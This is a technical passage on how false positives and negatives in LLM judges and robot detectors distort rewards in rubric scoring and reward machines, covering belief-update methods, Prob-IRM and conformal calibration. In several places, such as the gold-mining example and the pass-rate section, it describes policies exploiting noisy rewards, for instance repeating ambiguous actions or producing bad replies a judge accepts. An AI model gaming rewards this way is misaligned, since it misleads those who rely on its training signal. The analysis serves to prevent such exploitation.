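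A pretrained judge given the question "Does the reply tell the person to call emergency services now?" has already learned something about what these words mean from its training text. If nobody trains it on the reward, symmetries in the scoring formula can't make it swap g1 and g2, because it receives no feedback from the formula. If an engineer fine-tunes it on total scores, it can learn shortcuts.

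A language-model judge may read the question differently from the person who wrote it, or answer partly on the basis of style. Feuer and colleagues cite work that catalogues twelve types of bias in such judges, and other work that finds judges favour their own outputs and those of related models. Further studies report that scores shift with the order of the rubric, the labels used for the scores and the choice of reference answer. These findings justify testing for each effect, but the size of an effect in one judge is weak evidence of its size in another judge or on another question.

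Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how precisely judges' ratings predict human ratings. They used labelled examples to give each rating a range meant to contain the human score about 90% of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and one common method, the ranges for summaries averaged 1.15 points for factual consistency and 2.87 for coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. For step-by-step reasoning, they averaged between 3.0 and 3.8 points, out of a possible 4. The model dates from 2024, so newer judges may do better, but the difference between consistency and coherence is a good reason to measure each criterion separately.

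A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Feuer and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same material to measure this variation. For a yes/no predicate, the engineer should record how often the verdict flips between identical runs. If 4% of verdicts flip anyway, a 4% flip rate after a formatting change is not evidence of formatting bias.

### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

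Feuer and colleagues propose *bias-bounded evaluation*, which limits how much irrelevant changes can affect a judge's scores. It starts with a fixed batch of answers and a program that makes altered versions of the batch, for instance by reformatting an answer.

1. The judge scores the original batch and a number of altered versions.
2. The engineer computes the sensitivity Δ, the root-mean-square distance between the original scores and the altered ones.
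3. The engineer chooses a tolerance τ and a failure probability δ, and checks that τ > Δ√(2/δ).
4. If the check fails, the engineer shrinks all the scores towards a central value, which reduces Δ, until it passes.
5. The program adds random noise, up to a calculated maximum.

The guarantee is that a random alteration made by the same program has a probability of at most δ of moving the final scores by more than τ. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the factor √(2/δ) is about 14, so Δ must be below 0.035. A judge with Δ = 0.35 would need its scores shrunk to a tenth of their spread, so a gap of four points would become 0.4. In tests with four judges on a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, the processed scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

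The theorem holds for any amount of noise up to the maximum, however small, so the stability comes from the shrinking. This limits the theorem's use in training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and shrinking all of them towards the same value leaves every advantage unchanged. A judge that prefers bullet points would still push the model towards them just as strongly.

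The alterations also need to be chosen carefully. Feuer and colleagues list adding a subtle error to an answer as one option. A good judge should lower its score for such an answer, so limiting the score change would suppress a correct reaction.

They state several limits. The guarantee covers only one batch and one way of altering it. It covers an unknown bias only if that bias has no larger an effect than the biases measured. The sensitivity is estimated from a finite number of alterations, and if the estimate is too low, the true failure probability can exceed δ. They also don't claim that the scores are accurate or that the judge considers every aspect of an answer. In example A, a judge that never reports dangerous advice has a sensitivity of zero on v, so it meets the guarantee without any shrinking.

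## Working out how predicate errors change the reward

Once people have measured each predicate's false positives and false negatives, an engineer can work out how those errors change the reward. The effect depends on how the rule combines the verdicts, and often on whether the errors happen together.

### Weighted sums

When the judge finds no danger, the reward in example A is R = 0.5g1 + 0.3g2 + 0.2g3. A false positive raises it by the criterion's weight and a false negative lowers it by the same amount. Suppose the engineer has these measurements for harmless replies:

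| Criterion | Replies that truly meet it | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Wrong yeses, as a share of all replies | Wrong noes, as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 60% | 5% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| g2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| g3 | 50% | 4% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The expected error in the reward is

0.5(0.04 − 0.03) + 0.3(0.14 − 0.03) + 0.2(0.05 − 0.02) = 0.044.

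The reward is therefore 0.044 too high on average, whether or not the errors tend to occur on the same replies, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Adding the effects of the wrong yeses and wrong noes, instead of subtracting one from the other, gives 0.10. The measured reward differs from the true one by at most this much on average, counting each difference as positive whether it is too high or too low.

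Correlation changes how the errors are spread. Take a reply that meets none of the three criteria, with a false-positive rate of 10% on each. Its expected reward is 0.1 whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the reply gets the full reward of 1 one time in 1,000. If a confident tone triggers all three false positives together, it gets the full reward one time in ten. In a group of sixteen such replies, judged separately, the chance that at least one gets the full reward is 1.6% with independent errors and 81% when the errors occur together. GRPO then makes the reply that got the full reward more likely.

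The veto multiplies verdicts, so a correlation between the judge's misses and the score before the veto affects even the average reward. Suppose the judge misses the danger in 10% of dangerous replies, and dangerous replies average 0.6 before the veto. If the misses are unrelated to the score, the average undeserved reward is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. It rises to 0.10 if the judge misses danger only in polished replies that score 1, and falls to 0.02 if the missed replies score 0.2. The engineer should therefore measure both the miss rate and the scores of the missed replies.

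### Rules that need every verdict

Some rules give a reward only if every criterion holds. Suppose there are ten criteria and each verdict is wrong 5% of the time. The share of cases with all ten verdicts right could be anywhere between 50% and 95%:

- If no two errors ever fall on the same case, 10 × 5% = 50% of cases contain an error, so all ten verdicts are right in the other 50%.
- If the errors are independent, all ten are right in 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% of cases.
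- If the errors always fall on the same cases, all ten are right in 95%.

Whether the 95% is the best outcome depends on which errors occur together. Suppose a lenient judge answers yes on every criterion for 5% of replies and is right on the rest. It never withholds a deserved reward, but 5% of the time it wrongly rewards a reply that fails three of the ten criteria. If the errors were independent, that reply would need three false positives and no false negatives on the other seven criteria. The chance of that is 0.05³ × 0.95⁷, or about 1 in 11,000.

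The engineer can't distinguish these cases from a table of each predicate's error rate. They should apply the whole rule to labelled examples and count wrongly given and wrongly withheld rewards separately.

### Errors over a run

A robot's detectors give new verdicts at every step, so even small error rates add up. Suppose the detector for r, crossing on red, has a false-positive rate of 1% per step. In a run of 100 steps with no red crossing, the chance of at least one false alarm is

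1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

if the errors are independent. One false alarm before delivery ends the run, so the machine wrongly fails almost two thirds of clean runs that last this long. If the errors are perfectly correlated, for instance because a dirty lens causes a yes at every step in one run out of a hundred, it wrongly fails only 1%. To keep wrongly failed runs below 5% with independent errors, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000 per step.

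One possible fix is to count a red crossing only after two yeses in a row. If errors are independent, this cuts the share of wrongly failed runs from 63.4% to at most 1%, since there are 99 pairs of neighbouring steps and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of two false alarms. But it also causes more misses. Suppose a real crossing lasts four images and the detector misses the red light in half of them, independently. The crossing is then missed in 1 of 16 cases (about 6%) when one yes is enough, and in 8 of 16 (50%) when two in a row are needed. Given the polarity of r, only misses can lead to an undeserved reward. If the detector makes the same error on every image, the fix changes neither rate.

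A wrong verdict in a rubric affects one reply, but in a reward machine it can affect the rest of the run. The machine's next state depends only on its current state and the current label set, and the parcel robot's table has no row from Carrying back to Start. After a false yes on p at step 2, the machine stays in Carrying even if every verdict for the next 90 steps is right. The robot's policy normally takes the machine's state as an input, so the robot may drive to the customer's door with nothing to deliver. If the machine misses a pick-up, it stays in Start, and the robot keeps looking for a parcel it already has.

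To measure the combined effect of the errors without assuming anything about how they correlate, the engineer can replay recorded runs through the machine twice, once with people's labels and once with the verdicts. If the two rewards for a run differ, the errors changed its reward.

### Treating the machine's state as hidden

Li and colleagues, who studied noisy reward machines, model this as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of acting without seeing everything. The hidden state consists of the environment's true state and the machine's true state, which is the state the machine would be in if every label were correct. The agent has to infer both from its observations.

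They prove that if the rewards come from the true labels, replacing the detector can't change which behaviour is best. The detector computes its outputs from observations the agent already has, so a better detector only makes good behaviour easier to learn. If the detector's outputs determine the reward instead, replacing it changes the reward and may change which behaviour is best.

Li and colleagues split the agent into two parts. One estimates the machine's state, and the other chooses an action based on that estimate and the observations. The ideal estimate is the probability of each machine state given everything the agent has observed and done. Li and colleagues compare three ways of approximating it. In the formulas, δ(u, σ) is the next state the machine's table gives for current state u and label set σ.

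*Naive* treats the verdicts as true and tracks a single state:

û_t = δ(û_{t−1}, σ̂_t),

where σ̂_t is the label set that the detector reports at step t.

*Independent Belief Updating* (IBU) keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for every machine state. The detector gives a probability P_t(σ) for each label set, and the new belief is

b_t(u) = Σ b_{t−1}(u′) P_t(σ), summed over all pairs (u′, σ) with δ(u′, σ) = u.

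The belief in Carrying, for example, is the total probability of all the ways to arrive or stay there. Umili and colleagues use the same kind of update in their neural reward machines.

*Temporal Dependency Modelling* (TDM) has no step-by-step formula. A model, such as a neural network with memory, reads the whole history and outputs the belief directly:

b_t = M(everything observed and done up to step t).

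The network trains on recorded histories that include the true machine state at each step, so it can learn when two verdicts reflect the same piece of evidence.

#### Digging twice in the same place

In the example of a mining robot that mistakes iron pyrite for gold, the Naive method counts a cell as gold if its estimated probability of being gold is at least 50%. This misclassifies only one cell, which contains pyrite but is rated 60% likely to be gold.

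IBU handles a single dig well. If a cell has a 30% chance of holding gold, the belief that the robot has gold goes from 0 to 0.3 after one dig. But after a second dig in the same cell, it rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it is

1 − 0.7^k.

Each dig's 30% estimate may be reasonable on its own, but combining the estimates for ten digs in the same cell as if they were independent gives a 0.97 probability of finding gold. The true probability is still 0.3, because the cell either holds gold or it doesn't, and digging again reveals nothing new.

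In this small environment, Li and colleagues build TDM by applying IBU's update only the first time the robot digs in a cell. They note that earlier work uses similar solutions, but that these don't scale to environments with infinitely many states, where the agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. A learned model then has to identify which situations are alike.

#### Which methods can be right

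Li and colleagues call a method *consistent* if, with some ideal detector, it would produce the correct belief after every possible history. If the agent can observe the environment fully, all three methods are consistent, because an ideal detector could report the true labels. Otherwise, only TDM is consistent.

Naive fails because it can't represent a belief of 50%. IBU fails because it can't revise its beliefs about earlier steps. Suppose a blurred image gives a 50% chance that the parcel robot has picked up the parcel, so the belief in Carrying is 0.5. The next image clearly shows the parcel still on the shelf. The correct belief is now 0, but IBU can apply the new image only to the new step. Since no row leads from Carrying back to Start, its belief in having left Start stays at 0.5 or more, however good the detector is.

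Consistency is a weak requirement for TDM because its ideal model outputs the right answer, and a trained model may be far from that ideal.

### What the agents did

Li and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated environments, including Gold Mining and Traffic Light, the task with the reversing cars. In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and must make sure three chores are done before it leaves. In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of one of 18 colours, touches the pillar of that colour and then enters a portal.

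| Environment | What the agent is unsure of | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Whether a cell holds gold | Digs at a nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells, then goes to the depot |
| Traffic Light | The light's colour when it reverses | Often reverses through on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Faces the light and waits for green |
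| Kitchen | Which chores are already done | Enters the kitchen and finishes the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Enters the kitchen and finishes the chores |
| Colour Matching | Whether it is close enough to a pillar to count as touching it | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

The Kitchen result has the same cause as the repeated digging. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, and the robot can't check from outside the kitchen. IBU applies that chance again at every step, so after t steps its belief that a chore has been done is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps it is 98% for each chore, and the robot has no reason to go in.

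TDM learned about as fast as an agent with the true labels and reached similar final rewards in all four environments. An agent with memory but no access to the reward machine made little progress in any of them. Naive and IBU failed in Traffic Light and Kitchen even though Li and colleagues kept training the detectors there on new data from the policy, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain those failures.

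An agent can succeed even when its belief is wrong. In Kitchen, Naive predicts that every chore still needs doing. This is wrong for a third of the chores on average, but it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see which ones are left. In Colour Matching, Naive and IBU estimated the machine's state poorly on recordings of random behaviour. The policies trained with them seem to have compensated by driving closer to the pillars, where the detectors were more certain.

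Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a detector in Traffic Light, without extra training. On recorded runs, Naive and IBU estimated the machine's state nearly as well with it as with a detector trained on true labels. However, TDM needs a model trained for one particular reward machine, which GPT-4o can't supply. If an engineer edits the rules, the old training labels may no longer match the machine's states. Li and colleagues add that some transitions may be too rare in the data for the model to learn.

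#### When the verdicts also determine the reward

As with the reversing cars, the training rewards in all these experiments came from the true labels, so a robot that brought pyrite to the depot got no reward, even if it had misidentified the pyrite as gold. Li and colleagues leave training without true rewards to future work.

A reward built from learned predicates doesn't have this protection. If the Naive estimate determines the reward, the robot gets the full 1 for delivering pyrite. If the reward is IBU's probability of success, one dig in the 30% cell earns 0.3 on delivery and ten digs earn 0.97, for the same amount of gold. Training then favours repeated digging, and more training makes the problem worse.

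In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues compute rewards from learned meanings. They learn what each symbol refers to from a small set of recorded runs, then use the reward machine to combine the symbols into rewards for new tasks. Their agents handled new tasks better than agents that learned to interpret whole instructions directly, but errors in the learned symbols carry over into the reward.

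### Prob-IRM: learning the machine from noisy verdicts

Parać, Nodari and colleagues go further and assume that nobody has written the reward machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, learns the machine from noisy verdicts while it trains the policy. They introduced it for grid worlds in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024). The October 2026 version uses neural-network policies and also works in continuous environments.

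#### From error rates to probabilities

The method starts by converting each verdict to a probability. It needs the sensor's *sensitivity* (1 minus the false-negative rate), its *specificity* (1 minus the false-positive rate) and a *prior*, which is how often the proposition is true overall. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | yes) = sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity)(1 − prior)].

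In the worked example of Parac and colleagues, an agent looks for coffee on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. If the agent visits each cell 100 times, the 200 visits to coffee cells produce 198 correct detections, and the other 10,600 visits produce 106 false ones. So only 198 of the 304 detections, or 65%, are correct.

The red-light detector from the 1,000 labelled crossings has the same problem. Its false-positive rate is 1%, but ten of its 20 yeses were wrong, so a yes on r is correct only half the time.

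The prior also depends on the policy. Parac and colleagues estimate it from how often each proposition occurs in the environment, but an agent that has learned to fetch coffee visits the coffee machine more often than one that moves at random. If half of its visits were to coffee cells, the same yes would be correct 99% of the time. An engineer who uses this method should recheck the priors as training changes the agent's behaviour.

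#### Learning the machine

Prob-IRM updates its belief over machine states in the same way as IBU. It learns the machine itself in five steps:

1. The agent acts, and each run produces a sequence of probabilities for the propositions.
2. For every step, the program draws a yes or no for each proposition according to its probability. It does this ten times per run, which gives ten possible versions of what happened.
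3. Each version gets the run's true outcome, which is success, permanent failure or unfinished. Versions that come up more often get more weight, and so do versions with rarer outcomes.
4. A program called ILASP, which searches for logical rules that fit examples, finds the machine with the lowest total cost. The cost counts the length of the rules plus the weights of the examples that the machine gets wrong, so ILASP can ignore an unlikely version instead of adding a rule for it.
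5. The agent trains with this machine. If the belief at the end of each run disagrees too much with the true outcomes on average, ILASP runs again and the policy starts afresh.

The training reward is also computed from the belief, as the increase in the probability of Accepting minus the increase in the probability of Rejecting at each step. These rewards add up to at most 1 over a run, so the agent can't collect an unlimited reward from a loop. But its total can still approach 1 if it repeats an ambiguous event, as in the gold-mining example.

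#### Results

Parac and colleagues tested *sensor confidence* levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Confidence is the probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, that a yes from the sensor is right. With coffee in 2 of 108 cells, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%, so the sensor is wrong at about 0.5% of steps, not 20%. If the errors are independent, a run of 500 steps away from the coffee machines still has about a 90% chance of at least one false yes.

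The main experiments added noise only to the first proposition that each task needs, or to two in a task where either could come first. They compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives:

- A handwritten machine, with the same noisy verdicts and the same belief update, did about as well as Prob-IRM on most tasks and learned faster, because the agent didn't have to find the machine first. The main exception was a task of visiting four locations in order, where Prob-IRM did worse at a confidence of 0.8 because of one difficult setting.
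- A method that learns machines but treats every verdict as true did well on most tasks without noise and much worse with it.
- A recurrent network without a machine failed on all three grid tasks. In a continuous world of moving coloured balls, it solved two of the three tasks, but more slowly.

In a harder test, with every sensor noisy on the coffee task, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine, which has a transition straight from its first state to success for a step where coffee and office are both true. Such a transition is harmless with perfect labels but can do damage with noisy ones. The chance that both sensors are wrong is small at each step, but it builds up over a run. The program ends a run once the belief in the terminal states reaches 50%, so some runs stopped too early. The machine that ILASP learned accumulated this belief more slowly.

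Learned classifiers are closer to the detectors a real robot would use. Parac and colleagues trained simple ones on 1,000 random runs. The classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. F1 combines missed events and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. With these classifiers, neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten machine reached the best possible performance, though Prob-IRM was only slightly worse.

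Agents also did worse on longer tasks. At a confidence of 0.8, they did well on sequences of up to three locations, worse on four and much worse on five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful run without any label errors falls exponentially with the length of the task. ILASP then has few clean examples to learn from.

They also tried replacing the probabilities with a fixed cut-off. When a yes has a probability of 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 accepts every yes and the agent does well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejects every yes and the agent learns nothing.

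#### Limitations

Prob-IRM inherits IBU's assumption that each verdict is new evidence. In the coffee example, if an agent stays in the same cell and gets three yeses, its belief is 0.65 after the first, 0.88 after the second and 0.96 after the third. The final figure is too high if the three yeses repeat one reading, because the belief should still be 0.65, and too low if the sensor's errors are independent, because three yeses then justify a belief above 0.999. Parac and colleagues say that this had little practical effect in their experiments, but a neural detector that mistakes a shadow for a parcel may well make the same mistake every time the robot passes it.

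Prob-IRM also assumes that each proposition's probability depends only on its own sensor. Parac and Ardon relax this assumption in their work with vision-language models. They combine each proposition's true- and false-positive rates with a prior over whole label sets, which depends on the machine's state. If every object has both a colour and a shape, the prior can rule out a shape without a colour, so a yes on "circle" alone has less effect. This links verdicts only within one step, so it doesn't by itself stop a mistake repeated across steps from counting several times.

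Prob-IRM might also never settle on one machine. Because ILASP may ignore some examples, a new machine can misjudge examples that the old one handled correctly. Parac and colleagues construct a task, "visit A or B", in which the method alternates forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. They consider this unlikely in practice, because each switch eventually needs exponentially more runs than the last. Still, each new machine is a new rule skeleton, so an engineer has to repeat the proofs for it.

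The method also requires knowing for certain how each run ended. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. For the parcel robot, someone would have to confirm every delivery and every red crossing that ended a run, which is much of the labelling that a learned reward is supposed to save.

Finally, the learned machine may leave out a necessary step. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, every successful run includes both, and the shortest machine that fits those runs checks only for the office. The parcel robot can't deliver a parcel that it hasn't picked up, so ILASP could learn a machine that gives a reward for d alone. This machine gives the same rewards as the handwritten one on every real run if the labels are correct. But when the predicates are learned, a single false yes on d can trigger an undeserved reward,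 whereas the handwritten machine also needs an earlier yes on p.

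## Calibrating predicates to bound the error of the whole reward

A detector's error rate is an average, so an engineer can't use it to identify which verdicts to doubt. Combining several detectors' rates into one for a whole run also requires assumptions about how their errors correlate. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, helps with both problems. It replaces each verdict with a set of possible answers, such as {yes} for a clear image and {yes, no} for a blurred one, and limits how often the set leaves out the true answer.

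### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the detector for d, the delivery, gives a probability for "yes" and a probability for "no". The engineer sets aside 500 labelled images that played no part in training the detector. These are the *calibration set*. The engineer also chooses a failure rate δ, here 5%, and then takes three steps:

1. **Score.** For each calibration image, compute 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true answer. If it gave the true answer 0.9, the score is 0.1.
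2. **Quantile.** Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(500 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 476. Call this score q.
3. **Prediction set.** For a new image, keep every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a paper on translating instructions into temporal logic, gives the same rule for classifiers with any number of labels. If q = 0.7, the rule keeps every answer whose probability is at least 0.3. An image rated 90% yes gets the set {yes}, and one rated 60% yes gets {yes, no}. If q is below 0.5, some images get an empty set, which the engineer can safely replace with {yes, no}.

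The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability of at least 95%. It contains the true answer exactly when the new image's score is no higher than q, which means that score is among the lowest 476 of the 501 scores (the new one and the 500 others). If the 501 scores come in random order, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being among the lowest 476 is 476/501, or 95.01%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

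The "random order" condition, called *exchangeability*, means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new example together wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source meet it, but daytime calibration images and a night-time run don't. The proof holds however accurate the detector is, though a bad detector produces {yes, no} more often.

The method does little for a predicate that outputs only a verdict, because every score is then 0 or 1. If at least 476 of the 500 verdicts are right, q is 0 and every set contains only the verdict; otherwise, q is 1 and every set contains both answers. The engineer needs a graded signal, such as a probability or the share of yes answers across several prompts.

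The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 500 examples and no tied scores, coverage (the share of new cases whose prediction set contains the truth) will usually be between 93% and 97%. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 95% can use the 484th score instead of the 476th.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to visit two places and learns their positions from noisy sensors. They scored each calibration example by the larger of its two position errors and aimed for 95% coverage. Over 500 trials, coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Chance alone moves such figures by about a percentage point, so all three fit the theory. More calibration examples make coverage vary less between calibration sets but don't raise its average.

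In practice, conformal methods can cover less than the theorem guarantees. Sheng and colleagues compared nine of them for putting ranges around judges' ratings, with a coverage target of 90%. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method covered only 69% to 79% of the human ratings on four small reasoning datasets, while another covered 95% to 97% with wider ranges. They split each dataset at random, so a difference between calibration and test data can't explain the shortfall. One possible cause is that the method fits part of its model to the calibration examples, which breaks an assumption of the proof. An engineer should therefore check coverage on another batch of labelled examples.

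Changing the sets after calibration can also invalidate the guarantee. Suppose one judge's range for a rating is 1 to 2 and another's is 4 to 5. Averaging the endpoints gives 2.5 to 3.5, which excludes every rating in either range. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines judges' ranges with a weighted average of this kind, then restores the guarantee by calibrating again. It measures on fresh labelled examples how far the true rating falls outside the averaged range, and widens the range accordingly.

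### Covering a whole run

A 100-step run of the parcel robot produces 300 verdicts, one from each of three detectors at every step. The engineer wants all 300 sets to contain the true answer in at least 95% of runs.

One approach is to divide the 5% error budget equally, which allows each set a failure rate of 0.05/300 = 1/6000. The chance that at least one set fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within 5%. But this requires a lot of data. With K calibration examples, position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ has to exist in the sorted list, and Lindemann and colleagues show that this requires

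K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

For δ = 1/6000, each detector requires at least 5,999 examples. With one fewer, q is infinite and every set is {yes, no}. The examples should come from different runs, because neighbouring images in one run are too alike to count as separate draws.

The other approach treats a run as a single example. Its score is the worst of its 300 errors:

S = max over all steps and detectors of (1 − probability given to the true answer).

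With 500 labelled runs, q is again the 476th smallest score. In at least 95% of new runs, S is no higher than q, and in those runs all 300 sets contain the truth. The errors within a run can correlate in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

| | Split the 5% over 300 verdicts | Score each run by its worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate used for the quantile | 1/6000 | 5% |
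| Fewest runs before any set can exclude an answer | 5,999 | 19 |
| Labels per run | 3, from one random step | 300 |
| What correlation does | The bound holds but may be far too cautious | Already counted in each run's score |

Scoring whole runs takes fewer runs but more labels per run. Labelling 500 complete runs means 150,000 answers, but a person can mark the few steps where something happened and fill in "no" for the rest. Guaranteeing the whole run also means that one confusing image gives the run a high score. If more than 5% of runs contain an image where a detector gives the true answer a probability of only 0.02, q will be about 0.98 or higher, and any answer with a probability of 0.02 stays in the set.

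Polarity can make the sets smaller, because only a false yes on p, a false yes on d or a false no on r can lead to an undeserved reward. The engineer can score each run by the highest probability that a detector gave to any of these three errors. On a new run, a yes on p or d, or a no on r, counts only if its probability is above q. In at least 95% of runs, none of the three errors then counts, so the machine rewards a failed or unsafe delivery in at most 5% of runs.

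The 5% is a share of all runs, not of rewarded runs. If the robot receives a reward in only one run out of ten, half of its rewards could be undeserved without breaking the guarantee.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, bound the error rate among accepted verdicts instead. Their judge picks the better of two replies or abstains. It sees each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the two probabilities are averaged. An average near 50% counts as uncertain. The method then accepts as many verdicts as it can while the labelled examples satisfy

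wrong accepted verdicts − α × accepted verdicts ≤ −1,

where α is the permitted error rate. At α = 10%, a threshold with no errors needs at least 10 accepted verdicts, and one with five errors needs 60. In tests with this target, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong, on average over 1,000 random splits of the data.

The same test works for rewarded runs, with undeserved rewards as the errors. At α = 5%, a calibration set with two undeserved rewards would need at least 60 rewarded runs to pass. The engineer still has to decide what happens when the system abstains, and giving no reward is the cautious choice for the robot.

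### From undecided verdicts to a range of rewards

In example A, suppose the judge's sets are {yes} for g1 and g3, {no} for the veto v, and {yes, no} for g2, the question about symptoms and medicines. The reward is 0.7 if g2 = 0 and 1.0 if g2 = 1. The true reward is therefore between 0.7 and 1.0 if all four sets contain the true answers. To ensure this for at least 95% of replies, the engineer scores each calibration reply by the worst of its four errors, as with the robot's runs.

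Because the formula is monotone, two calculations give the lowest and highest possible reward, however many verdicts are undecided. The first sets every undecided g to 0 and an undecided v to 1, which gives the lowest reward. The second does the opposite, which gives the highest. A formula that isn't monotone could reach its lowest value at some mixture of answers, so a program would have to try every combination.

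An undecided veto has a much larger effect than an undecided g2. If all three criteria get a yes and v gets {yes, no}, the reward could be anything from 0 to 1.

The same method works for the reward machine if two copies run side by side. The pessimistic copy treats an undecided p or d as no and an undecided r as yes, and the optimistic copy does the reverse. Suppose the robot's pick-up is undecided, its later delivery is certain, and r is a clear no throughout. The pessimistic copy stays in Start and gives a reward of 0, while the optimistic copy moves to Carrying and then gives a reward of 1. One undecided r before delivery reduces the lower reward to 0, so a detector that is often undecided about the traffic light will leave most runs with a range of 0 to 1.

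Training needs a single number, and the low end of the range is the safest choice because in at least 95% of cases it is no higher than the reward the behaviour deserves. Sheng and colleagues found that the midpoint of a range tends to agree with human ratings better than the judge's own rating does, but a midpoint would give a reward of 0.5 to a polished reply that may contain dangerous advice. However, using the low end rewards a policy for making the judge more certain, whether or not the reply has improved.

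### Monitors for temporal logic

Engineers who monitor robots and aircraft have a similar problem, but their uncertainty is about the future, because they want to know during a run whether the system is about to break a rule. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses signal temporal logic, in which the basic statements are inequalities such as "the distance to the pedestrian is at least 2 metres". Each formula has a truth value and a *robustness*, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and grows with the margin. If a car's closest approach to the pedestrian is 5 metres, the robustness of this rule is 3.

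They describe two methods, both of which start from a neural network's prediction of the rest of the run:

- The *direct* method calibrates the robustness itself. On past runs, the engineer computes predicted robustness minus true robustness and takes a quantile C. If C = 1 and the prediction for a new run is 3, the true robustness is at least 2 with the chosen confidence, so the run will satisfy the rule.
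- The *indirect* method first puts a region around each predicted position. It then finds the lowest robustness that the formula could have for positions within these regions.

Passing sets of verdicts through the parcel robot's machine resembles the indirect method. That method's regions, like the verdict sets, don't depend on the formula, so an engineer who edits the rule can reuse them. The direct method can give a tighter bound because it ignores prediction errors that don't affect the rule's result, but its bound covers only one formula. It also needs a graded quantity. The robot's reward is 0 or 1 and gives the same all-or-nothing scores as a bare verdict, so the engineer could calibrate the belief in Accepting instead.

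The guarantees for both methods assume that the calibration runs and the new run come from the same distribution. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues tested the methods in simulations of an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

In *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) train a network to imitate a formal checking tool that is too slow to use during a run. The network predicts whether the system can reach a violation from its current state, and conformal prediction identifies the predictions that are too unreliable to use. When the checking tool can't determine the label for a training example, they treat the case pessimistically, as the pessimistic copy of the reward machine does with an undecided verdict.

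### Correcting an average pass rate

Sometimes an engineer only needs to know what share of replies truly meet a criterion, for instance to report whether training has helped. Estimating that share takes less data than bounding the error of each reward. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978.

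Let θ be the true pass rate and p the share of replies that the judge passes. The judge passes good replies at a rate equal to its sensitivity and bad ones at a rate of 1 minus its specificity, so

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 80% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The true share of good replies is then 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. If the specificity is 0.60 instead, the true share is 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. The observed 80% is slightly too low for the first judge and well above the truth for the second, because the error depends on how many good replies the judge fails relative to how many bad ones it passes.

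A drop in specificity can make training look more successful than it was. Suppose the judge passed 70% of replies before training, when its specificity was 0.90, and passes 80% afterwards. If the model has learned to write bad replies that the judge passes, and specificity has fallen to 0.60, the true share of good replies has risen only from 0.71 to 0.73. Most of the ten-point gain is judge error. An engineer who kept using the old specificity would report that the share had risen to 0.82.

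The measured error rates are uncertain, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For the judge with a specificity of 0.90, if people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad replies, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.79 to 0.88, however many replies the judge has graded. Narrowing it requires more human labels. Here, labels on good replies help most, because good replies are more common and errors on them contribute most of the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad replies.

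They also claim that the estimate stays unbiased when the calibration and test data differ. Under the formula, the mix of good and bad replies, θ, can change freely because the formula solves for it, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must stay the same. If a policy finds new kinds of bad replies that the judge accepts, the specificity changes.

The correction makes rewards right on average but doesn't repair individual ones. When it is applied to single verdicts from the judge with a specificity of 0.90, a yes counts as 1.06 and a no as −0.12. Each wrong verdict now moves the reward by 1.18 times the criterion's weight, so the least reliable criteria become the noisiest.

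### Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting

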